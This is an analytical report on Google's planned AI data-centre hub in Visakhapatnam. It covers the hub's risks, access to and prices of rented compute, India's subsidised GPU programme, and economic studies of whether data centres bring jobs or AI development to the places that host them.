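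War is less likely but harder to plan for. Visakhapatnam is the headquarters of the Indian Navy's Eastern Command, and the navy is building a base for nuclear submarines near Rambilli, where one of the three campuses will stand. In 1971 the Pakistani submarine Ghazi sank off the city's harbour while on a mission against the Indian fleet. Visakhapatnam is well over 1,000 km from Pakistan, too far for small drones but within reach of longer-range missiles. The hub would probably not be the main target in a war with Pakistan, but Sasovo shows that a data centre beside a military supplier can burn whether or not it was the intended target. India could reduce the danger a little by keeping military computing out of the hub, since under the law of armed conflict a building that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target.

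The new cables make India as a whole less vulnerable, because they come ashore far from its main landing points at Mumbai and Chennai. The route around the Cape of Good Hope also avoids the Red Sea. The hub itself gains less, because all three cables are due to come ashore at one landing station, and damage there or on the nearby seabed could cut all three at once. Indian users could still reach the chips over land, and traffic for other countries could go through Mumbai or Chennai if the inland fibre has enough capacity.

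Google already runs cloud regions in Mumbai and Delhi, both far outside the path of any storm that hits Visakhapatnam, so customers can keep a distant backup without sending data abroad, which was not possible in Bahrain. Storing a second copy is fairly cheap, but replacing a gigawatt of accelerators at short notice is probably impossible. After a long failure, most of the hub's customers would therefore have to wait, and Google would decide whose work to restore first unless its contracts or Indian law already set the order.

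## Who gets to use the capacity that a country hosts?

The owner of the chips decides who uses them. People in the host country get a share if they can pay for it or if their government has bargained for one. Google says it will use the Visakhapatnam hub to run its own products and serve cloud customers, but it does not appear to have published any share of capacity, price or priority for Indian users. The lack of published terms may matter less than it seems, because India already has more than 45,000 accelerators that developers can rent at a subsidised price, and most are reportedly idle.

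### How owners divide up their chips

The owner of AI chips can use them for its own products, lease them to an AI developer for several years, or rent them by the hour to anyone with an account. Governments can also buy computing time and pass it on to researchers and start-ups. All these users compete for the same machines, so a hospital that wants 50 GPUs next week cannot have the ones that a developer has leased until 2031.

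Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. If chips enter service about three months after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the world's operating total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 11% |
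| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory together | roughly half of what their parent companies own | about 15% |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the power capacity it rents. The other figures are based on leaked memos, reported spending and guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips. Even so, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, companies that run open models, systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and AI for images, biology or robotics.

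Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes outside customers' own work and businesses' use of Gemini. DeepMind and products such as recommendations share the other half.

The largest developers are taking a growing share of compute. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and that their compute grows a third faster each year than the total. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A developer can already rent an entire site in another city. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

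### What Google has said about the hub

Google's hub will support Search, Gemini, Maps, YouTube, and voice and translation services, as well as external cloud customers, according to *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). In an October 2026 interview with the New Indian Express about the hub's users, Alexander Smith, who works on Google's infrastructure in the Asia-Pacific region, called the planned capabilities "very multi-purpose and adaptable", a broad description that commits Google to few specifics.

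If the hub followed Google's company-wide pattern, about half of its capacity would go to the cloud business, but India would not necessarily get that half because the cloud customers could be anywhere. The national tax holiday does not push Google towards Indian customers either. Mint's *The great compute buildout* describes it as relief for foreign cloud providers that serve customers around the world from Indian data centres.

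Indians will use some of the hub's output. Someone in Hyderabad who watches YouTube or asks Gemini a question may well be using a chip in Visakhapatnam. But getting computing time to build something depends on Google's prices and on how many chips it sets aside for rent.

Smith gave two examples of Indian work that more local infrastructure would help. One is Indian-language voice tools from developers such as Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that uses Google's open Gemma models. The other is a project with Aravind Eye Hospital that detects diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, in photographs of the eye. He said infrastructure now has to grow so that screening can spread from one hospital to hundreds.

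The eye-screening example is a weak argument for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. A model might need about 100 billion operations to classify one photograph, so an H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could process roughly 1,000 a second. At that rate, one chip could process a photograph for each of the roughly 100 million people with diabetes in India in a little over a day. A shortage of cameras, trained staff or follow-up treatment seems much more likely to limit screening than a shortage of accelerators. Voice tools for hundreds of millions of people would need more computing, so they are a better argument for local chips.

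### What it costs to rent

A developer without its own chips pays by the GPU-hour. For a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at 35% utilisation, the number of hours is:

10²⁴ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 800,000 H100-hours

At $2.50 an hour, this costs $2 million. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, takes 500 times as long and costs $1 billion.

The assumed price of $2.50 is probably too low by now. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year, which it attributed mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding 30% gives $3.25.

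Actual prices vary widely with the size and date of the contract. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If it averaged about 1 million H100-equivalents over the year, it paid roughly $1.80 per hour for each. Anthropic's $15 billion for Colossus would come to $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if it covered Colossus 1 alone. The true figure is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium.

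A third price comes from the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, under which companies bid to supply accelerators. The lowest bid for an H100 was around 140 rupees an hour, or about $1.60 at the exchange rate used for the hub's budget, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

| Training run | H100-hours | At $2.50 | At $3.25 | At the Indian bid of $1.60 |
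|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8 million | $2.0 million | $2.6 million | $1.3 million |
| 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 32 million | $80 million | $104 million | $51 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 401 million | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.64 billion |

These sums cover only one successful training run. They exclude the cost of experiments, failed attempts, data, salaries and serving the finished model.

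### Location, money or permission?

A well-funded start-up almost anywhere can carry out a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, the Indian company Soket Labs released EKA-1 in November 2026. The model has 26.3 billion parameters, and Soket trained it on about 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Rediff's *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026). At six FLOP per parameter and token, that would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure is lower because the model is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

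For runs of that size, the location of the chips hardly matters. For example, the Indian company ZenteiQ trained two other models released at the same event, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, from scratch on Google Cloud TPUs, according to The Tribune's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhīr 2B and 5B*. It had access to Google's chips about two years before the hub's first phase is due to open.

Indian AI start-ups cannot afford the largest training runs. They raised $1.3 billion between them last year, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, and one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $3.25 an hour would cost all of it. The government could not easily fill the gap. The IndiaAI Mission's compute budget is 4,563 crore rupees (about $520 million) over five years, about as much as Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend per day in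 2026. Even at the lowest Indian bid, that budget would cover about four-fifths of such a run.

A developer with the money would also have to find the chips. To finish in 90 days, the run needs about 186,000 H100s at once, and few owners have that many free. Because the long contracts tie up existing capacity, a developer that arrives late may have to wait for new construction even if it can pay the going rate.

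The main obstacle for Chinese developers is getting permission, because the American export rule of November 2026 requires a licence once a data centre provides them with more compute than about 760 H100s. Indian developers face no such limit at present. But the American order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 away from its users in June 2026 shows that permission can be withdrawn quickly, even from paying customers.

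So for most training, location is the weakest of the three limits. It becomes decisive when the law requires data to stay in the country. A developer may also prefer local chips because it expects trouble getting permission later.

### India's subsidised accelerators

The IndiaAI Mission makes local chips cheap to use, though private companies own most of them. The government approves these companies as suppliers, lists their accelerators on a common portal and pays part of the user's bill. The Mission's stock grew from 38,231 GPUs in March 2026 to more than 45,000 by June, Financial Express reports. The June figure is about 7.5% of the number of H100s that the Visakhapatnam hub could in theory run, and some of the Mission's chips are slower than H100s.

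Users pay around 65 rupees, or $0.74, per GPU-hour. The lowest bids after three rounds averaged nearly 115 rupees, so the user's price is roughly what remains after a 40% subsidy. Companies that build foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) can have all their computing costs covered, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

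Of the 190 projects that the mission had approved by March, the largest group, 78, was for government entities, followed by 46 for start-ups and small businesses, 30 for early-stage start-ups and 27 for universities and researchers, as IANS (2026) reported from a parliamentary reply. These counts do not measure how much computing each group uses, and a single model builder may use more than all the universities together.

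By August the total was 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). This is a very small amount of computing:

9.3 million hours ÷ 45,000 GPUs ≈ 207 hours

The approved work would keep the full stock busy for less than nine days. Even if all of it ran on H100s, it would total about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

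*Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, concludes that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it. Financial Express quotes its finding that nearly 80% of the GPUs are unused. If only a fifth of 45,000 GPUs ran all year, they would provide 79 million GPU-hours, far more than the 9.3 million approved. The official figure may exclude the large allocations to foundation-model builders, or commercial customers may account for the difference. Either way, a senior official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

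In response, the government will probably encourage the suppliers to sell spare time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In the next bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs, it also plans to buy five years of computing time and allocate it as applications arrive. If it buys every hour, the total will be 438 million GPU-hours, about 47 times what the 237 projects have received. This purchase protects the suppliers from weak demand, but the public will pay for any hours that nobody uses.

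Rhodium Group attributes the weak demand mainly to factors other than chips. India's big IT companies deploy AI services for clients in many countries and prefer global clouds, which comply with the rules in all those countries. Indians mostly use foreign AI products, which run on foreign clouds. Start-ups are short of capital. Few of them train models, and most build applications on established cloud platforms because that is easier and faster. Singh reports something similar in *India's AI compute race*, where Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, says his firm mainly uses GPUs to adapt and run existing models.

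The programme has still produced models. Sarvam AI released two, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Gnani.AI built a speech-to-speech model, BharatGen a multilingual model and Avataar AI a video generator. The mission has selected 20 foundation-model proposals. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry says the mission is also supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*).

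Releases and parameter counts do not measure quality or use, so it is hard to judge how good these models are. The subsidy probably mattered most for the larger models. A firm that needs $50 million of computing gains much more from free chips than one that needs $5,000 to adapt an open model.

Experts disagree about who should get the GPUs. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that a first-come-first-served system could favour institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give language and safety researchers a basic allocation with little paperwork, and let start-ups get more by showing results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wants to concentrate the GPUs on a few strong teams because scale matters so much for frontier models. Most of the GPUs are idle, so India can already do what Subbarao wants. Balaji's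 point applies to large blocks of linked chips, which are scarcer than single GPUs because the stock comes from 15 suppliers.

Nishant Sahdev questions this approach in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Compute takes up over 40% of the mission's budget, and he thinks it will get cheaper without India's help. He would rather spend the money on data in India's many languages, which no foreign company will collect just because chips improve. Datasets get about 200 crore rupees, or 2% of the total.

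The 30% rise in GPU-hour prices in 2026 weakens his argument a little, but he is mainly talking about the cost of reaching a given level of ability, which can fall even as GPU-hours become more expensive. The idle GPUs are stronger evidence in his favour, because further subsidy is likely to do more good elsewhere when the subsidised input is already in surplus.

### Public compute in Europe and access in Africa

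Public supercomputers can train large AI models when a few teams get large allocations, as two European examples show. BLOOM, released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and works in 46 languages. An international group of researchers trained it on 384 A100s in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, over about three and a half months. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. By the same formula as before, this took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 5 million H100-hours, which is more than half the computing that India's mission had approved for 237 projects.

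Neither model matched the best commercial ones of its time, but both are open, so others can study and adapt them. The comparison gives some support to Balaji's view and also suggests that a country can train a respectable model on a few thousand public chips, without a foreign company's gigawatt campus.

Most African countries are in a much weaker position. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) collects published figures on the continent's infrastructure. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centres, and South Africa has far more of them than any other African country. Researchers elsewhere on the continent have mostly had to rent from cloud regions in Europe or the United States, at extra cost and with longer delays. Access to GPUs is still very limited outside the main technology centres. The paper counts data centres rather than chips,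 so it cannot show how much AI compute anyone in Lagos or Nairobi can get.

For many Africans, the first obstacle to using AI is internet access. Only about 38% of Africans were online in 2024, and one gigabyte of mobile data costs around 5% of average monthly income. A local GPU cluster would help a university in Nairobi, but it would not make a chatbot affordable for a farmer without a smartphone. Unreliable electricity also makes local clusters harder to run, so renting chips abroad may remain the practical choice for many African developers for years.

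### Does more compute lead to better research?

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at the three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The team used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper and checked its accuracy against 400 papers that people had read. They measured each paper's computing resources by multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed, using the largest set-up in the paper.

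Hardware was far more concentrated than recognition. In the citation data, which cover 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers by GPU capability accounted for 84–90% of the total capability in each year but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Among the high-compute papers, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. Papers that used more hardware tended to be cited more, but most high-compute papers were not highly cited, and most of the highly cited papers used less hardware.

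The researchers also compared papers on the same topic from the same year, allowing for differences in conference and team size. A tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Adding GPU capability to the statistical model increased the share of variation in rankings it explained by only 0.4 percentage points. When the researchers used another method to adjust citations for the field, the rise was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

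These findings do not show what would happen if a researcher got more GPUs. Well-known teams may attract both hardware and citations, and Chen and colleagues could not rule this out, although they tried to control for reputation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the data do not include how long the GPUs ran. A paper that uses a commercial model through the internet may also depend on thousands of chips without mentioning them.

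A more serious limit for policy is that the study includes only published papers, so it misses people who gave up on an idea because they had no GPU. It also does not cover work at the scale of frontier models. The median set-up in 2025 had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, about that of one and a quarter H100s. The results therefore suggest that a typical NLP researcher needs a few good GPUs and would gain little from a much larger allocation. They cannot show whether a country needs thousands of chips to train a competitive model.

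### Local chips or rented ones?

Data rules are the clearest reason for local capacity. The Reserve Bank of India requires companies to store payment data in the country, so a bank that wants to run AI on those records has good reason to want accelerators there. Mint says that India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act also requires companies to store identity, location and user-log data in India. That seems too broad, because the Act as passed in 2023 generally allows transfers abroad unless the government restricts them. Fewer users therefore probably have a legal need for chips in India than supporters of local data centres suggest.

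Local chips are also useful for a few applications where latency matters, such as voice assistants. They let an Indian company offer foreign open models on its own terms, too. In November 2026 Sarvam announced Token Factory, a service that runs the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as well as Google's Gemma. Critics objected that a company with state support was selling access to Chinese models. Krishnan defended it, partly because the service runs from India and partly because AI companies need revenue. He has a point about access, because customers of such a service do not depend on a foreign cloud company to keep their accounts open.

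The argument about skills is less convincing for the hub than for public compute. A team that trains its own model on IndiaAI's GPUs learns how to prepare data, divide the work among chips and recover from failures. The team could learn the same things on rented chips in Oregon. Indian developers will not learn these skills from Google running its own systems in Visakhapatnam unless they get time on the machines.

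Renting abroad gives a developer more choice of chips and suppliers, and the developer can stop paying when the project ends. Rhodium Group found that most Indian companies already send their AI work to global clouds, even with cheap GPUs at home, which suggests that they value this flexibility highly. Renting abroad is probably the right choice for ordinary commercial work. Local capacity is worth paying extra for when the data cannot leave India, or when a service has to keep running even if access is cut off from abroad. In the second case, an Indian company also has to run the capacity.

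Hosting could still help Indian developers if India used its bargaining power to reserve part of the hub. One per cent of a site full of H100s would be 6,000 chips, or about 53 million GPU-hours a year, more than five times what the 237 IndiaAI projects have received. A linked block of chips would be much more valuable than scattered spare hours, which would be of little use because India already has plenty of them. The block could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days and one the size of Llama 3.1 405B's in a little over seven months. Sarvam could use such a block for its trillion-parameter model, but most of the 237 projects would not need one.

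## Do large data centres draw AI development to the places that host them?

Large data centres probably do not draw AI development to the places that host them on their own. The best American studies find that a large data centre brings some local jobs, but none measures whether anyone nearby starts building AI models. Ireland and Malaysia host a great deal of computing and have produced few notable models, while France and the United Arab Emirates had well-known developers before they had very large AI sites. In Visakhapatnam, the state government promises around 200,000 jobs, but Google puts the number of permanent jobs in the hundreds.

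### What a shift would look like

A data centre draws AI development to a place if the place ends up with more AI models, researchers, firms or patents than it would have had otherwise. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in Visakhapatnam without the hub, so they need a comparison, usually a group of similar places without a data centre. For example, they could count job advertisements for machine-learning engineers in Visakhapatnam, Kochi, Coimbatore and Bhubaneswar every year from 2024. If the count rose equally fast in all four cities, the hub would probably not be the cause.

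There is reason to doubt that the hub will draw much AI development to Visakhapatnam. A car factory needs its workers nearby, but an engineer in Bengaluru can use chips in Visakhapatnam or Oregon without moving.

Large data centres could still draw AI development to an area indirectly. The operator might open a research office next to the site, or its technicians might leave to found companies. Several data centres together might attract specialised suppliers and give a city a reputation that brings in engineers. These effects are plausible, but if they are common, we should see them in places that have hosted large data centres for years.

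### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies choose sites with plenty of power, fibre and land, and these are often places that were growing anyway. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, studied 93 American counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. Private employment in these counties had already grown by 13.6% from 2003 to 2007, compared with 7.8% in other counties. They were also about eight times as large.

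A standard regression that allows for fixed differences between counties, but not for different growth rates, suggests that a data centre raises private employment by 15% and employment in the information sector by 41%. Bahar and Wright therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each host county, they took a weighted average of counties without a large data centre, with weights chosen so that employment in the average had moved like the host's before the opening. The effect is the gap that appears afterwards:

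gap = log(jobs in the host county) − sum of [weight × log(jobs in each comparison county)]

Six years after the opening, the gap was 4.2% for private employment and 22.4% for information-sector employment. The cruder comparison had therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the apparent effect on private employment and almost half of the apparent effect on information jobs.

### What American counties gained

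Bahar and Wright have since revised these results, and the new ones are much less favourable to data centres. The May 2026 version had estimated about 4,400 extra private-sector jobs in the median host county, 500 of them in the information sector. That estimate was already surprising, since by their own account a typical hyperscale campus employs only 50 to 200 people on site.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports revised results from a sample that now has about 1,500 facilities. The comparison group is places where a company announced a data centre and later cancelled it, with 52 such projects. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, which together seem to account for the 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical host county. Wages did not change, although the May version reported a rise of about 3%. House prices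 rose by 2–5%.

The 56% refers to a much smaller industry than the earlier 22%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In the earlier data, data processing made up about 14% of information employment in the median host county, so a 56% rise in data processing would add only about 8% to the information sector.

Places where a project was cancelled are a better comparison than ordinary counties because a company had already judged them suitable. But if the company cancelled because of a weak grid or a hostile council, the same problem may also have held back other employers. With only 52 cancellations, the yearly estimates are also noisy.

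(Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are general donors to Brookings, which says that donations did not influence the findings. The revision made the results less flattering to the industry, so there is no obvious sign that they did.)

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, a University of Chicago working paper, dealt with the choice of sites in another way. They looked for growth in data centres that local conditions in the 1990s and later could not have caused. Their method, a shift-share design, multiplies a county's old characteristics by the growth of the industry abroad:

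predicted growth = old local characteristic × growth of data-centre revenue outside the United States

One characteristic was how close the county is to the long-distance fibre network, and the other was its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. The researchers compared changes in about 3,100 counties from 1995 to 2020. When a county's cumulative data-centre revenue increased roughly 2.7-fold, total employment rose by 3.9%, data-processing employment by 29% and the number of business establishments by 6%. The effect on construction jobs was very large in the early years and small by 2020.

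The college share is a questionable choice because counties with many urban graduates in 1980 might well have gained technology jobs by 2020 even without a data centre. When the researchers compare counties only with others in the same state, the estimated effect on total employment falls to 2.6% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the college share with a measure of how cheaply the local terrain let companies lay long-distance routes. They still find gains in total employment, construction and wages, but the new abstract does not mention data-processing employment.

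The type of place seems to matter more than the size of the project. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer term. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%, while the gains in less populous counties were negligible. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* adds that unemployment did fall slightly in the non-metropolitan counties. Yue and Zeng argue that cities gain more because they already have the contractors, suppliers and engineers a data centre needs, while rural counties have to bring them in.

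Alvarez and colleagues object that counties do not get their first data centre at random, so the comparison may still include growth that would have happened anyway. The criticism is fair, and Bahar and Wright's revision suggests that the choice of comparison group can greatly change the answer.

The most sceptical study is *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by the economist Michael Hicks. Using quarterly data for the 254 counties of Texas, he found about 195 extra jobs in commercial building for each new data centre, but no statistically significant change in information employment. He thinks many of the new data-processing jobs are old telecommunications jobs under a different industry code. Reclassification cannot fully explain Bahar and Wright's revised results, because they show telecommunications employment rising as well.

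Hicks concludes that the net effect on jobs is zero, which goes further than his evidence. His estimate for data processing was 153 extra jobs, with a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and the 100 to 200 jobs in the revised Bahar and Wright results.

| Study | Comparison | Main result | Other outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | 93 host counties and weighted averages of others | Private jobs +4.2%, information jobs +22% | Wages, house prices |
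| Bahar and Wright, revised (Brookings) | About 1,500 facilities and 52 cancelled projects | 100–200 jobs in a typical county | Wages, house prices |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May 2026 | About 3,100 counties, 1995–2020 | Total jobs +3.9% per unit of data-centre growth | Income, house and electricity prices |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data centre | Jobs +4.1% in metropolitan counties, negligible elsewhere | Wages, businesses, electricity prices |
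| Hicks | Texas counties | No significant change in information jobs | Construction jobs |

None of the five studies measures AI development. They do not count AI models, researchers, patents or start-ups, and "data processing" is mainly the industry code for running data centres. Most of the facilities also opened before the AI boom and did ordinary cloud work. The studies are useful here mainly because they limit how large an effect is plausible. If a data centre adds 100 to 200 jobs to a typical county, it cannot also have brought a large AI industry there.

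### Do technology firms move in next door?

*What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), a follow-up note, provides the closest evidence on AI firms. It splits the information sector into smaller industries, of which software publishers are probably the nearest to AI developers. Six years after a data centre opened, software publishers' employment was 3.6% higher in counties with a hyperscale centre and 18% higher in those with a colocation centre, whose owner rents space to other companies. If big cloud companies attracted software firms, the hyperscale figure should be the larger one.

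The note also compares online job advertisements within 25 km of a new hyperscale site with those 25 to 50 km away, before and after the site opened. Software publishers and technology consultancies did not post more jobs after the opening at any distance from the site. Many of these firms have offices near data centres, but the offices were there before the data centres opened. Bahar and Wright conclude that these firms stay in old centres of talent such as San Francisco and Seattle rather than move to be near a new data centre.

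Other data-centre companies did come, and their job advertisements within 5 km rose by 184%, though this amounts to only about 92 extra postings at a time and comes from 17 sites. Bahar and Wright also describe a pattern in which streaming firms settle 5 to 10 km away and web-search firms 10 to 25 km away. This pattern looks doubtful because two of their five results for technology industries that were significant at the 5% level were declines, including a 41% fall for web-search firms 5 to 10 km away. The note also uses the earlier sample, so its figures may change in a revision.

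Its case studies are perhaps more persuasive. Microsoft has been building data centres in Quincy, a small town in Washington State, for about twenty years, and Meta and Apple have large campuses in Prineville, Oregon. Both towns still have very few other firms that use much computing. Quincy did get a new high school, a library and a city hall. Loudoun County in Virginia has both data centres and many technology firms, but America Online moved there in 1996, ten years before Amazon opened its first data centre in the county.

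The newest American sites fit this pattern so far. The developers that use the campuses in New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene do their research mainly in and around San Francisco. These sites are a few years old, so it is too early to say what will develop around them. But law, language and access to capital are much the same in Indiana and California, so comparing places within the United States isolates the effect of hosting a data centre better than most comparisons between countries do.

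Visakhapatnam is much larger than Quincy, with about 2.5 million people, several universities and a port, and other companies also plan large data centres there. In Bahar and Wright's May results, counties with several large facilities gained 26% in information employment, while those with only one had no significant gain. If these results apply to India at all, Visakhapatnam is one of the likelier places to benefit.

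### Countries that host chips and countries that build models

The United States leads in both hosting data centres and developing AI, and China is second in both, but the link between hosting and development is much weaker in other countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the computing that went into notable models, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it as of August 2026. Despite the title, the chart sorts models by the developer's country, so it shows who develops AI, not where the chips are.

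About 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in other countries, but they develop almost none of the largest models. One reason is that many of the chips there run finished models or do other work. Another is that foreign developers train their models there. China's Moonshot, for example, reportedly trained Kimi K3 in Thailand.

Four examples show how differently hosting and development can combine.

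| Place | Hosting | Model development | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Data centres used about 22% of metered electricity in 2024 | No internationally known developer of large models | Hosting |
| Johor, Malaysia | One campus alone has more than 260,000 H100-equivalents | A few Malay-language models | Mostly hosting |
| United Arab Emirates | A 5 GW campus, planned in phases | Falcon and Jais, both released in 2023 | Development |
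| France | Public supercomputers, with larger private sites now planned | Mistral AI | Development |

Ireland has hosted large American data centres for well over a decade, and the companies that own them employ thousands of people in Dublin, but the country has not produced a prominent AI developer. This suggests that hosting data centres is not enough, though Ireland is an imperfect test because most of its large American data centres were built for general cloud services and may hold few accelerators.

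Johor has far more AI hardware, but most of it is recent. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate with data centres in the state, released a Malay-language model called ILMU in 2025. Hosting may have helped development here, but YTL is a domestic company that controls its own chips, so its experience is a poor guide to a site run by Google.

The Emirati models Falcon and Jais came years before Stargate UAE and were trained on chips that were abroad or controlled by someone else. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon on chips it rented from Amazon. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California.

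In France, former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023 and released their first model that September. They used chips from CoreWeave and a public supercomputer in Italy. Mistral announced a large data centre of its own near Paris only in 2025, when it already had customers and investors.

Public supercomputers are a partial exception. Free computing time on one drew the international group behind BLOOM to France, but a commercial data centre does not offer free time simply because it is in the country.

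These four examples show that a country can host large amounts of compute without becoming an AI developer, and that a developer can start without local compute. They cannot settle whether data centres cause AI development nearby, and someone could choose other examples.

### Talent, capital and the direction of cause

Talent explains several of these cases better than hosting does. Mistral's founders had learned to train large models at American companies' laboratories in Europe. London has had DeepMind since 2010, although Google does much of its computing in the United States. India trains many excellent researchers, but the American research group MacroPolo estimated that only about a fifth of leading AI researchers with Indian first degrees worked in India in 2022. A data centre in Visakhapatnam gives the others little reason to return unless somebody there also offers them research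 jobs.

Capital is just as important for the largest models. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures leave out most state funding, so they understate China's total. The effects of capital and talent are hard to separate, because investment goes to places that already have researchers and pays for the salaries that attract more of them.

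Causation may also run from developers to compute. A developer raises money and orders computing capacity, and a cloud company builds it wherever it can get power quickly. This would explain why countries that lead in AI development also lead in compute, even though the data centres are often far from the developers' offices. DeepSeek's history also fits this explanation. The company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already had money and mathematicians when it bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, before DeepSeek was founded.

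Compute still matters, as Chinese companies under export controls have found. But a shortage of chips matters only where people would use more of them if they could. India's subsidised accelerators are mostly idle, which suggests that something else is holding back its developers now.

Google's plans also separate data centres from AI development. Its existing Indian offices are in Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Gurugram, Mumbai and Pune, according to Business Standard, and in February 2025 it opened one of its largest offices in the world in Bengaluru. Its plans for Visakhapatnam do not appear to include an AI research laboratory. Opening one would probably do more for AI development in the city than adding another hundred megawatts of chips.

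### Where the 188,000 jobs come from

Andhra Pradesh projects that the hub will create an average of 188,000 direct and indirect jobs a year from 2028 to 2032, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The state cites Google's own economic analysis and an assessment by Access Partnership, a consultancy that has produced economic studies for Google before. It is unclear who paid for this assessment. At the groundbreaking in April 2026, the state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, promised at least 200,000 jobs.

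Google's figures for direct jobs are far lower. It expects 4,200 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *'Struggling with water scarcity'* (2026).

The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Models of the kind that usually produce such forecasts add up three types of job, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains:

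total jobs = direct + indirect + induced

Direct jobs are held by the people who build and operate the data centre. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as a cement works. Induced jobs come from the workers' spending, for instance in restaurants. Modellers estimate indirect and induced jobs with multipliers, which come from tables of how much each industry buys from the others.

The results are gross figures, so if an electrician leaves a shipyard to work on the data centre, the model counts a new job, whether or not the shipyard finds a replacement. Hicks points out that this in effect assumes an unlimited supply of workers. That assumption is closer to the truth in Andhra Pradesh than in Texas, because many people there have little or no regular work, but specialists in high-voltage equipment will be scarce in both places.

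Even for a gross figure, 188,000 is hard to believe. Suppose that the hub has 5,000 direct workers in an average year, which is generous given Google's numbers. Each of them would have to support about 37 other jobs:

(188,000 − 5,000) ÷ 5,000 ≈ 37

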